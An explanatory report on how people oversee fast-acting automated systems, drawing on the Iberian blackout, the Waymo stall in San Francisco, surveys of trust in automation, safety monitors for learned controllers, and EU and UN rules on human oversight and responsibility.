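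Spain allowed its 400 kV lines to run at up to 435 kV, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Meyer-Tien reports in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could switch off at 435 or 440 kV. Spain's upper limit was therefore at most 5 kV below a voltage that could disconnect power stations. The panel also found that many protection settings broke the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, so some disconnections were false activations even by the rules of the time.

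This was a common-cause failure, although the plants had no fault in common. They had different owners and equipment, but they all measured roughly the same voltage and responded in the same way. A reactor is safer when several channels react together to a real danger, but in Spain the plants' simultaneous reaction made the danger worse.

The last automatic defence was also unsuited to the problem. Relays disconnected customers as planned. This helps when generation is short, but it reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

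No person could have stopped the chain of events in 24 seconds. One of the causes was that Spanish operators switched by hand the shunt reactors that lower the voltage, although machines could disconnect generators almost instantly. The operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage was low during earlier oscillations. When the final rise began, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Staff had no time to connect the rest, so more automation would have helped.

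People did have time to act earlier in the day, since the voltage had been varying noticeably from 10:30. Spain's energy minister, quoted in Daily Sabah's *‘Overvoltage’ triggered major April blackout, Spain says*, said the chain reaction could only have been managed by steps taken beforehand. Who should have taken those steps is in dispute. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, asked for a review of protection settings to prevent further incorrect disconnections. That request directs attention to the owners of power stations. The European panel also criticised how some conventional generators had controlled voltage, but it left liability to the national authorities. Grid operators made up much of the panel, though its two leaders came from countries that had kept their power, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

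The machines shut the system down in less than half a minute. People then took about 12 hours to restore supply in Portugal and 16 in Spain, Digital Substation reports.

### Taxis that asked for help at the same time

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

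Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, the company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. These requests spiked during the power cut, and delays in answering them contributed to congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile phone networks also failed, so the power cut increased the need for remote help and may have disrupted the cars' connection to it.

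Such a queue can form quickly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 assistants each need a minute to answer a request, so they can handle 20 a minute. If requests rise by 50%, from 20 to 30 a minute, 100 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes for an answer. While it waits, it blocks a lane and perhaps another taxi, as Stanford CIS noticed in images from that evening.

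None of these decisions was time-critical on its own, so stopping and asking for help is normally a reasonable rule. It is also what the Cruise car should have done after its collision. The rule became harmful when many cars followed it at once and shared one small group of helpers. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem.

Human drivers with the same view of the junction would mostly have kept moving, because they didn't need permission from a call centre. This suggests they would have caused less congestion, but not that they would have been safer, because human drivers also make mistakes at dark signals and sometimes drive straight through them.

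Philip Koopman, who wrote the Cruise analysis, told Fortune (2025) that the software in Waymo's cars did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and said that the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts.

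In an earthquake, stalled taxis could block fire engines. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. The public account of the stall is weaker evidence than the other cases because it relies heavily on Waymo's own statements, which omit how many cars stopped and for how long.

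### Why these reports cannot give rates

Accident investigators seldom study trips that end safely, so their reports can establish that a chain of events is possible, but usually not how often it happens or how many accidents the same machine prevents. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, but that number doesn't show how often the software lost track of someone and an attentive safety driver took over.

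The Qantas report is unusual in giving the total flying time, but one such dive in 28 million flight hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 5 million hours to one in about a billion. Airbus has since changed the software, so this range doesn't apply to the aircraft flying now.

Comparisons with a person also tend to favour the person, because investigators ask what an alert driver or a well-trained pilot would have done, and they already know which hazard mattered. The drivers whom machines replace include people who look at their phones, as the woman in the Uber car did. But companies often supply the evidence about their own machines, which can bias it in the machine's favour. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Koopman recommends assuming that even the later, far more detailed reports describe events as favourably to the company as possible.

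Harmless failures could fill some of the gaps, because they can reveal the same mechanism before anyone dies. The unit that sent false data to Flight 72's computers had sent the same kind of data on the same aircraft in September 2006, without causing a dive. The Lion Air crew who switched off the stabiliser motor landed safely the night before the crash, but their report to the airline's engineers did not mention that they had needed to switch it off.

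## What operators and the public say in surveys

Surveys show what people accept and expect, including whether most pilots trust a machine that may take the controls from them. Accident investigations can establish what one crew did, but not what most pilots think. These attitudes matter because operators can switch off a machine they distrust and voters can press for a ban. Survey answers are weak evidence about safety, since few respondents have seen the machine handle an emergency.

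### Fighter pilots

Researchers began interviewing F-16 pilots soon after Auto GCAS, the system that pulls a diving jet away from the ground, entered service in 2014. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* lists visits to bases in Alaska, South Carolina, Italy and South Korea. The team, including Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, used semi-structured interviews, which cover set topics but let people answer in their own words.

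In the first-year results of *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), pilots generally trusted the system but remained somewhat sceptical. Its reliable performance, including lives saved, strengthened their trust. They tended to blame problems on the hardware. They also said that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation, which removes one reason to switch the system off.

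Test pilots who had earlier worked on Auto GCAS trusted it partly because its algorithm avoided *nuisance activations*, the false activations that interrupt ordinary flying. Saves are rare, so most pilots only hear about them happening to someone else. But if the designers had set the trigger too early, each pilot might have experienced nuisance activations perhaps several times a month. The system could then have lost pilots' trust long before its first save, which the press reported in February 2015.

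Interviews can identify reasons for trust but cannot measure how much one save or one nuisance activation changes it. An online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots linked trust to the pilots' characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation. The survey could not separate cause from effect, because pilots who already trust a system may also remember its record more favourably.

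### Military officers

Most officers have no comparable experience of autonomous weapons, so researchers ask them about imaginary systems. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The military will choose many of its future generals and admirals from this group. The survey used a *conjoint experiment*, in which each officer judges descriptions of systems whose features vary at random. If officers trust the versions with human oversight more, the oversight must be the reason, because differences in the other features average out.

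The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features, so a single figure for "trust in AI" would be misleading. The experiment concerned strategic decisions, which usually allow more time than a missile attack does. Officers might accept less oversight for a ship's last line of defence, or want more oversight for a weapon that targets people.

In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, Lushenko argues that distrust is a military disadvantage, because doubtful officers may take longer to approve targets. The delay matters most when the response window is short. But more trust is not always better, because people also need to doubt the machine when it is wrong. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much.

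In a May 2025 experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were asked to identify a target with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. They showed some signs of judging the algorithm's strengths and weaknesses better than 702 members of the public in nine countries did. However, the target was hypothetical, and the cadets faced no threat of attack.

### Engineers who expect people to step back

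Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Nearly all described having a person in the loop as the current default. Bosch and colleagues write that a move to having a person on the loop is "widely anticipated", though they name only four interviewees who expected it. The study is about using generative AI to build software. Most of the 18 work on products such as banking or government systems, and a few build machines that act on the physical world.

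One of those few, a consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry, wanted to keep people in the loop at first and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. He also described engineers who extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In the next test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency cut-off had to stop it.

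An architect of driver-assistance systems was more pessimistic. His target is one failure in 100 million hours, and he said the industry lacks methods to show that it has met such a target. Driving alone could not provide that evidence soon, because even a perfect record over Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would cover only about 18 million hours, assuming an average of 15 mph.

These engineers expect people to be less involved mainly because confidence will grow, and several added that AI already produces work faster than people can check it. Neither reason is about operators having too little time to respond. An underwater vehicle on an inspection can often stop and wait for an answer, so much of this automation would go ahead even if operators had ten times as long to respond.

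An interviewee in defence surveillance said that national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, so people cannot merely supervise such decisions, however good the technology becomes. He expected that law to change quickly in a war.

### Riding without a driver

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*. When asked how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, 71% answered "not too" or "not at all", 16% "somewhat", and 7% "extremely" or "very".

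People also believe that driverless cars are more dangerous than cars with human drivers. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), which surveyed 1,112 US adult citizens in early May, 65% said a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7% said a driverless car was. When the alternative was a car they drove themselves, the split was 72% to 8%. Only 17% counted fewer accidents among the advantages of a driverless taxi, while 45% counted not having to tip.

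Crash records contradict the respondents' unfavourable view of driverless cars, at least for Waymo. A poll cannot refute those records, just as a favourable poll could not have made Cruise's cars safe. But the respondents were judging driverless cars in general, and most live where no driverless taxis operate.

In a June 2026 YouGov survey of 1,053 London residents, published by the Greater London Authority, 42% opposed driverless passenger vehicles and 29% supported them. The most common concern, at 48%, was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies. This category includes both situations where reacting quickly matters most, such as a child stepping into the road, and unusual ones that leave plenty of time, such as the San Francisco power cut. A survey that separated the two would be more useful to regulators.

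Many people want a person at the wheel as a safeguard. In a Toronto poll reported by HeadTopics' *64% of Torontonians back Waymo testing with human driver*, 64% supported tests with a driver on board, but 36% supported paid rides without one. If both rides cost $20 and arrived at the same time, 71% would choose the one with a driver and 15% the Waymo. With $5 off the Waymo ride, its share rose to 27%. A driver may not respond in time, as in Tempe, but could help with a closed road or a confused passenger.

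Attitudes vary considerably between countries. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy. According to the figures in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, the share who would feel very or fairly comfortable riding in a self-driving car ranged from 20% in Britain to 43% in Singapore, with the United States at 31%. The US figure is higher than the 23% in Pew's survey who would be at least somewhat comfortable, but the two surveys used different answer scales.

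### Whether a ride changes minds

In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had already taken a driverless ride answered "extremely" or "very" when asked how comfortable they would be in such a car. Among people who had never taken one, only 5% did. This gap may exist because nervous people avoid driverless cars, rather than because riding in one makes people more comfortable.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Riders were 5% of adults in the survey, so comfortable riders made up about 2% of adults and comfortable non-riders a little under 5%. If riding changed nobody's mind, about 30% of the people who were already comfortable must have taken a ride, compared with 3% of everyone else. In YouGov's May poll, only 19% of Americans said that driverless taxis operated in their city or town, so comfortable people would have to be unusually likely to live near the taxis or travel to them.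 That is possible, since the companies launched in cities with many technology workers, but it seems more likely that riding reassured some people.

Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey by Cox Automotive, a company that serves car dealers. Among people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, 83% said their view had improved after a ride. This figure compares the same people's views before and after, but it relies on memory and includes only those willing to try a ride. Among people who had never ridden in one, 61% were uncomfortable without a human driver, and 64% would want the car to be "significantly safer" than a person.

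Cox's sample also looks unusual. Riders made up 18% of it, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, more than three times Pew's figure. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used a driverless ride service, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Offering free rides to a random half of a group and then surveying everyone would give better evidence than any of these polls.

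Most people form their opinions of driverless vehicles without having ridden in one, and those opinions have not steadily improved. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on about 2,000 respondents a year. Trust in SAE Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises, rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5, which need no supervision, fell. Comfort with fully automated trains grew but comfort with robotaxis declined, perhaps because trains run on rails and are more predictable.

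The foundation also followed 316 drivers who answered both early and late in the period. More than half of those who first wanted Level 4 or 5 later chose a lower level. Some of that is inevitable, because people at the top of a scale can move only down, but the share of the whole group who wanted either level also fell, from 34% to 25%. Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports a rise in trust over a shorter period. In AAA's 2025 survey, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier.

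### Machines that kill

Poll results on autonomous weapons vary widely depending on the question. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for safeguards on AI, commissioned the *National Tracking Poll* (2026). ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports another American survey. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) covers a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation.

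| Poll of Americans | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARI, March 2026, 2,200 adults | Whether AI weapons should ever decide by themselves to take a life in war | 29% agree, 57% disagree |
| Same poll | Requiring an operator's approval before an AI system can take a life | 72% support, 13% oppose |
| ITIF, February 2026 | Whether a human should always make the final decision on lethal force | 79% say yes |
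| Gallup, published September 2025 | Developing autonomous weapons | 39% support, 48% oppose |
| Same poll | Developing them if other countries do so first | 53% support |

The two answers in ARI's poll are hard to reconcile, because people who would sometimes let a weapon decide for itself outnumbered those who opposed a rule against it by more than two to one. Part of the reason may be that the first question began "Do you believe" but offered degrees of agreement as answers. In Gallup's poll, mentioning foreign rivals raised support by 14 percentage points. A respondent could also consistently support developing a weapon while insisting that a human approve its use.

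For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The defence system had the least support in every country. Support for military uses in general was higher among people who saw AI as beneficial and, unexpectedly, among people who saw it as risky. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of those who saw AI as risky regard its military use as a strategic necessity.

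None of these questions describes a ship with 16 seconds to stop a missile. "Enemy units" could mean drones, tanks or soldiers, and "take a life" excludes most missile defence. The answers show broad opposition to machines that kill people without approval, but not whether the public would want Phalanx to wait for a sailor's approval. Many respondents also know little about current practice. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) describes a September 2026 poll in which only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the US military's use of AI in the war with Iran.

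### What drivers switch off

Drivers' behaviour does not always match their survey answers. US drivers trust Level 2 automation most, yet the AAA Foundation cites several studies in which drivers often disengaged it or stopped using it. Other drivers misused it by doing something else while the car steered. The foundation gives no rate for either behaviour.

Researchers can inspect cars, instead of asking owners, to see whether driver-assistance systems are switched on. In 2017, IIHS reported on nearly 1,000 vehicles that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Systems that warn or brake before a frontal crash were on in 93% of the vehicles that had them, but systems that keep a car in its lane were on in only 51%.

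The difference fits the simulator experiments, in which drivers accepted automatic braking more readily than a machine that resisted their steering. It also fits the fighter pilots' dislike of nuisance activations, because a lane system may beep or tug at the wheel several times on one trip, while an emergency brake can go years without activating. The inspections don't show which explanation is right. Some cars also switch their emergency brake back on at every start, so part of the 93% may reflect the manufacturer's default setting more than the owner's choice.

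Car makers could learn more by recording when drivers switch a feature off and what it had just done. If most drivers switched it off within minutes of a false activation, the feature would need a better detector. If they also switched it off after correct activations, designers would have to reconsider how it intervenes.

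## Oversight when nobody can approve each action

A driver who dislikes a lane-keeping system can switch it off before setting out. But a burst of automatic braking is over before anyone could object, so a right to veto it would have no practical effect.

Approving each action is only one way to control a machine. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, use a classification by Baum and Laux that does not count such approval as oversight, because a person who must approve every output is a step in the process. An overseer stands outside the process and can correct it before the machine runs, while it runs or afterwards.

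### What people can decide, and when

The first decision is whether to use an autonomous system at all. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, advises owners of power stations, waterworks and similar plants. It tells them to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI. For AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), led by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), suggests that organisations also consider dropping low-value tasks instead of automating them.

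People who deploy a machine can still choose its operating limits, the readings that trigger it and the actions it may take. A doctor sets the heart rate at which a defibrillator responds, and safety staff load a rocket's flight limits before launch. Sharma and Pursiainen call a similar arrangement "human-in-command": people define goals, safety limits and when a problem must go to someone senior, and the machine works within those bounds. They recommend it for crises and disaster recovery, but people also choose the settings of an ordinary relay in advance.

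Limits set in advance depend on predictions, which can stay wrong for a long time. Cardiologists, for example, programmed defibrillators to act too soon until a trial showed that waiting was better. Each limit therefore needs a review date and a person responsible for reviewing it, especially in learned systems, whose behaviour is harder to predict.

A supervisor who cannot judge each action of a running machine can still judge whether it should be running. The conditions that determine this usually change slowly. For example, airliners may appear near a warship, snow may begin to fall where a taxi fleet is operating, or the mobile network may fail. A person can respond within minutes by switching the machine to another mode or stopping it, even if each of its actions takes milliseconds.

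A supervisor can limit how often a faulty machine repeats a mistake by switching it off. If the machine acts wrongly every five seconds and the supervisor needs a minute to notice and stop it, it makes about 12 mistakes. Designers can reduce that to three by making the machine wait for a person after three actions. This cap is useful only where waiting is safe, which it would not be for a ship under attack by ten missiles.

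After a machine has acted, people can read its logs, investigate, and change or withdraw it. This comes too late for the first victims, but recalling a whole fleet after one car's accident can protect other people, as when Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. CISA recommends recording times, inputs and outputs, and logging the AI's decisions under its own identity. Otherwise an investigator may be unable to tell whether an operator or the software opened a valve. Logs of uneventful operation are also useful because they show how much the machines operated, which is needed to calculate accident rates.

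Reviewing logs is tedious, however. Faas and colleagues spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not see whether their feedback made any difference. The lecturer used it to update the assistant only once. A redesigned interface helped by letting them pick out conversations worth reading, but they still doubted their influence. The sample was tiny and the work was not urgent, but someone who reads braking logs has a similar job, and would probably do it better if the company reported back what it had changed.

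### A simple monitor for a complex controller

When no person can check an action in time, engineers can have a second machine check it. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes one way to do this. A complex controller runs the system while a monitor calculates whether the situation is still recoverable. When it is about to become unrecoverable, the monitor passes control to a much simpler controller. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the complex one. Auto GCAS works in a similar way, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

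Consider a delivery vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), steered by a learned planner. The monitor has its own radar and checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second. The simple controller can only cut the power and brake. At each check, the monitor assumes that the planner will do the worst thing it can, which is to accelerate, until the brakes take hold. The distance the vehicle needs is

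*vT* + *pT*²/2 + (*v* + *pT*)²/2*a* + *m*

where *v* is its speed, *p* the greatest acceleration the planner can command, *a* the braking and *m* a margin for radar error. *T* is the time until the brakes work if the monitor waits for one more check. Let *T* be 0.3 seconds (0.1 until the next check and 0.2 for the brakes), *p* 2 m/s², *a* 6 m/s² and *m* 2 metres. The vehicle then needs about 14.5 metres.

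Now suppose the planner misclassifies a parked trailer as open road. At 20 metres the monitor does nothing, because the planner still has time to correct the error. The monitor switches control at the first check that gives less than 14.5 metres, without a diagnosis of the planner's error. If that check gives 14 metres, the vehicle travels 2 metres before the brakes take effect and 8.3 metres while braking, and stops 3.7 metres from the trailer.

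Control must not return to the planner as soon as the vehicle has stopped, or the planner may drive at the trailer again. It is reasonable to keep the vehicle still until a person has looked at the situation, because the emergency is over and there is time to ask.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the same vehicle hits the trailer at 19 km/h. The designers could assume wet roads all year, but then the monitor would intervene at nearly 24 metres and would often interrupt a planner that was driving well.

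The scheme also relies on having a safe state to switch to. A car should not stop on a level crossing. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback controller has to keep it flying and find a runway, as Garmin's Autoland does. A controller that can do this is complex and needs extensive verification of its own, so most of the advantage of a simple fallback is lost. An insulin pump can fall back to a preset flow of insulin, which is simple and usually safe for some hours, but not indefinitely.

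Monitors can also cause a system-wide failure even when each one acts correctly. In Spain in 2025, devices that protected individual generators from high voltage brought down the whole grid.

According to Sharma and Pursiainen, a 2024 technical report from the standards organisations ISO and IEC deals with placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. A companion specification covers how to check that people can observe a system and take control of it in time.

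### When the monitor has the same blind spots

A monitor helps little if it fails in the same situations as the controller. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, puts this into a formula. The article is about software security, but the reasoning applies to any pair of machines in which one checks the other:

chance that an error escapes = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

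The covariance is positive when the same situations tend to be difficult for both machines. To see how much this can matter, suppose low sun dazzles the cameras during 1% of driving.

| Conditions | Share of driving | Planner makes a dangerous error | Monitor would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Everything else | 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Average | | About 0.1% | About 1% |

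An error escapes in about one in 4,000 situations, which is 25 times the rate of one in 100,000 that an engineer would get by multiplying the averages. Nearly all of these errors happen in low sun, so giving the monitor a radar would do more good than making its camera software slightly better everywhere.

Ghanem argues that buying the monitor from a different company does not ensure that it is independent of the controller, because the two companies may train their models on much the same data. Testers can measure this lack of independence by comparing how often the monitor misses the controller's own errors with how often it misses errors planted by the testers. Within the range of faults they cover, fixed calculations and mathematical proofs usually fail differently from learned models.

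In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Ghanem points out that a person also stops being an independent check if they read the machine's assessment before forming an opinion. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft had little information besides the machine's assessment.

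### Limiting the damage of a wrong action

Some errors will escape every check, so designers also limit what a wrong action can do. Boeing did this when it repaired MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, before the aircraft returned to service in late 2020. The repaired software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree, which makes a false activation less likely. Boeing also made a false activation survivable by letting MCAS act only once for each event and preventing it from moving the stabiliser further than the pilots could counter by pulling on the control column.

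Limits have a downside when the danger is real. Control-IQ's cap on insulin corrections protects against an overdose but leaves glucose high for longer. A hard limit on braking would be worse, because when a car needs full braking force, it needs it immediately. Designers can limit an action most tightly when the system can do more of it later.

Releasing a machine in stages limits the number of people exposed to a fault. Suppose a software update causes one crash per 10,000 vehicle-days, and the company needs ten days after the first crash to find the fault and withdraw the update. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, the first crash happens after about a day, and ten more follow on average. If only 100 cars have the update, an average of 0.1 more crashes follow the first. But the first crash then takes about 100 days to happen, and few companies want to wait that long between updates.

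Industrial plants can do much of this testing before anyone is exposed to danger. CISA advises operators to try the AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then in the plant. The Australian-led guidance on AI agents recommends starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. That limits the harm from early mistakes, but a good record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how a system will handle emergencies. A driverless car, for example, can complete thousands of uneventful trips without encountering a child who runs into the road.

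### What the rules require

The main European rule on oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and stop the system in a safe state.

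Article 14 requires human confirmation only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face. Two competent people must each verify the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control. For everything else, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Sharma and Pursiainen read the Act as permitting fully automated operation, with safeguards that can include built-in constraints the system cannot override.

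The text does not define "effectively" for a machine that finishes acting before its overseer can press the stop button. A strict reader could conclude that nobody effectively oversees such a machine. A more workable reading requires the overseer to be able to follow the machine's general behaviour and switch it off, which is possible for a learned grid controller even if each of its actions takes 50 milliseconds.

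No court will have to choose between these readings soon, because an amending law has postponed the duties. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, six days after that law took effect. National Law Review reports that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

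Many time-critical machines fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act excludes military systems, and its recitals exclude software that only applies rules written by people, such as the settings of a conventional relay. Separate EU safety laws govern cars and civil aircraft.

The newest international rules for cars are two parallel texts on automated driving, approved in June 2026 by the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to put into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is still a draft and would let countries recognise each other's approvals. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it will count as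 adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

Under these rules, nobody has to approve each of the car's actions. Manufacturers must present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, before it goes on the road, and must keep monitoring it once it is there. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulations rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Each vehicle must also carry a recorder for safety-related events, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*.

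The regulations distinguish systems that need a "fallback user", who takes over on request, from those that do not. A car that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". This term implies a smaller reduction in risk than the industry's "minimal risk condition", which the Cruise car was trying to reach.

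The January 2026 draft of the global regulation on automated driving systems used a "competent and careful human driver" as its standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is stricter than outperforming the average human driver, but harder to test, since hardly any crash data cover careful drivers alone. Regulators will have to rely on simulations and on models of how such a driver would respond.

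CISA and its partners are much warier of letting AI act by itself, though their guidance is voluntary. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of a plant without a human in the loop, and warn that problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". That risk could equally justify using faster machines, and the agencies would leave the fast work to conventional automation, partly because AI may be too slow to meet a plant's timing requirements. They want plants to return to non-AI systems when the AI's performance falls below a threshold, and say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

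| Rules | Approval of each action? | Supervision? | Limits set beforehand? | Room for time-critical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Only for some biometric identification | Yes, with a way to stop | Yes, through measures built in before sale | Yes, by implication |
| UN rules on automated driving | No | Only where the system needs a fallback user | Yes | Yes, since the car does all the driving |
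| Guidance from CISA and partners | Recommended for AI in active control | Yes | Yes | Little for AI, but conventional automation can act |

Sharma and Pursiainen's proposal for learned systems that balance power grids within milliseconds conflicts with the cyber agencies' advice. For now, grid operators lose little by following that advice, because relays and ordinary controllers already do this work. They would lose more if a learned controller proved clearly better at preventing blackouts. Its owner could then use the agencies' own criteria (tests, fallbacks and known error rates) to argue for an exception.

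### Control without a finger on the button

The rules combine approval, supervision and prior limits but don't specify which counts as control. Much of the debate on this question uses the phrase *meaningful human control*. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36 and say it still has no universally accepted definition.

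In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an influential account of human control over machines. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to approve an action, or even to be present.

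By this account, a well-programmed defibrillator is under human control even when its patient is unconscious. It responds to what its doctor cares about, a deadly heart rhythm, and the doctor understands the settings and is responsible for them. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was under weaker control, even though its crew decided to fire, because the system did not distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft, which was what mattered to the crew. The account explains both cases better than asking whether a person was in the loop.

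Tracing is harder in a large company. One team trains the model, another sets its thresholds and a manager decides how many people supervise it, so perhaps no individual understands the whole system. The conditions also don't specify how much tracking is enough. Liu and Xu concede that meaningful human control is more a philosophy than a theory people can apply directly.

Their recommendation is flawed because it leaves out time. They would let AI decide low-risk matters alone, require supervision for moderate risks, and restrict AI to advice when the risk is high. A defibrillator handles about as high a risk as exists, but advice would be useless to its patient. Ghanem's framework for software is more suitable because it considers how urgent and reversible an action is, as well as its consequences. It leaves people to decide what the machine is supposed to do, answer for it, and halt it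 as a last resort.

### The person who takes the blame

Critics doubt that control through design works so well in organisations. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples, in a 2019 paper, were the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

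Those two cases were selected, but there is also experimental support. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that people judging hypothetical crashes blamed the machine less than the human when a car's driver and its automation had both made mistakes. The legal outcome of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe was similar. A prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime in 2019, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly at fault, because she had been watching a television programme, but Uber's engineers had chosen to suppress emergency braking for one second, and its managers had stopped putting a second person in the car.

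Removing the human operator can shift the blame back to the company. In October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat was involved in a crash. Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers in California without a driver, and its chief executive resigned. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine over its incomplete reports of the crash. A nominal supervisor can therefore be worse than none if they cannot prevent accidents but make it easier for the company to avoid responsibility.

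Lawmakers can settle some questions of responsibility in advance. The FIA, the international motoring federation, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly gives the person in the driver's seat immunity from prosecution for most driving offences arising from how an authorised car drives itself.

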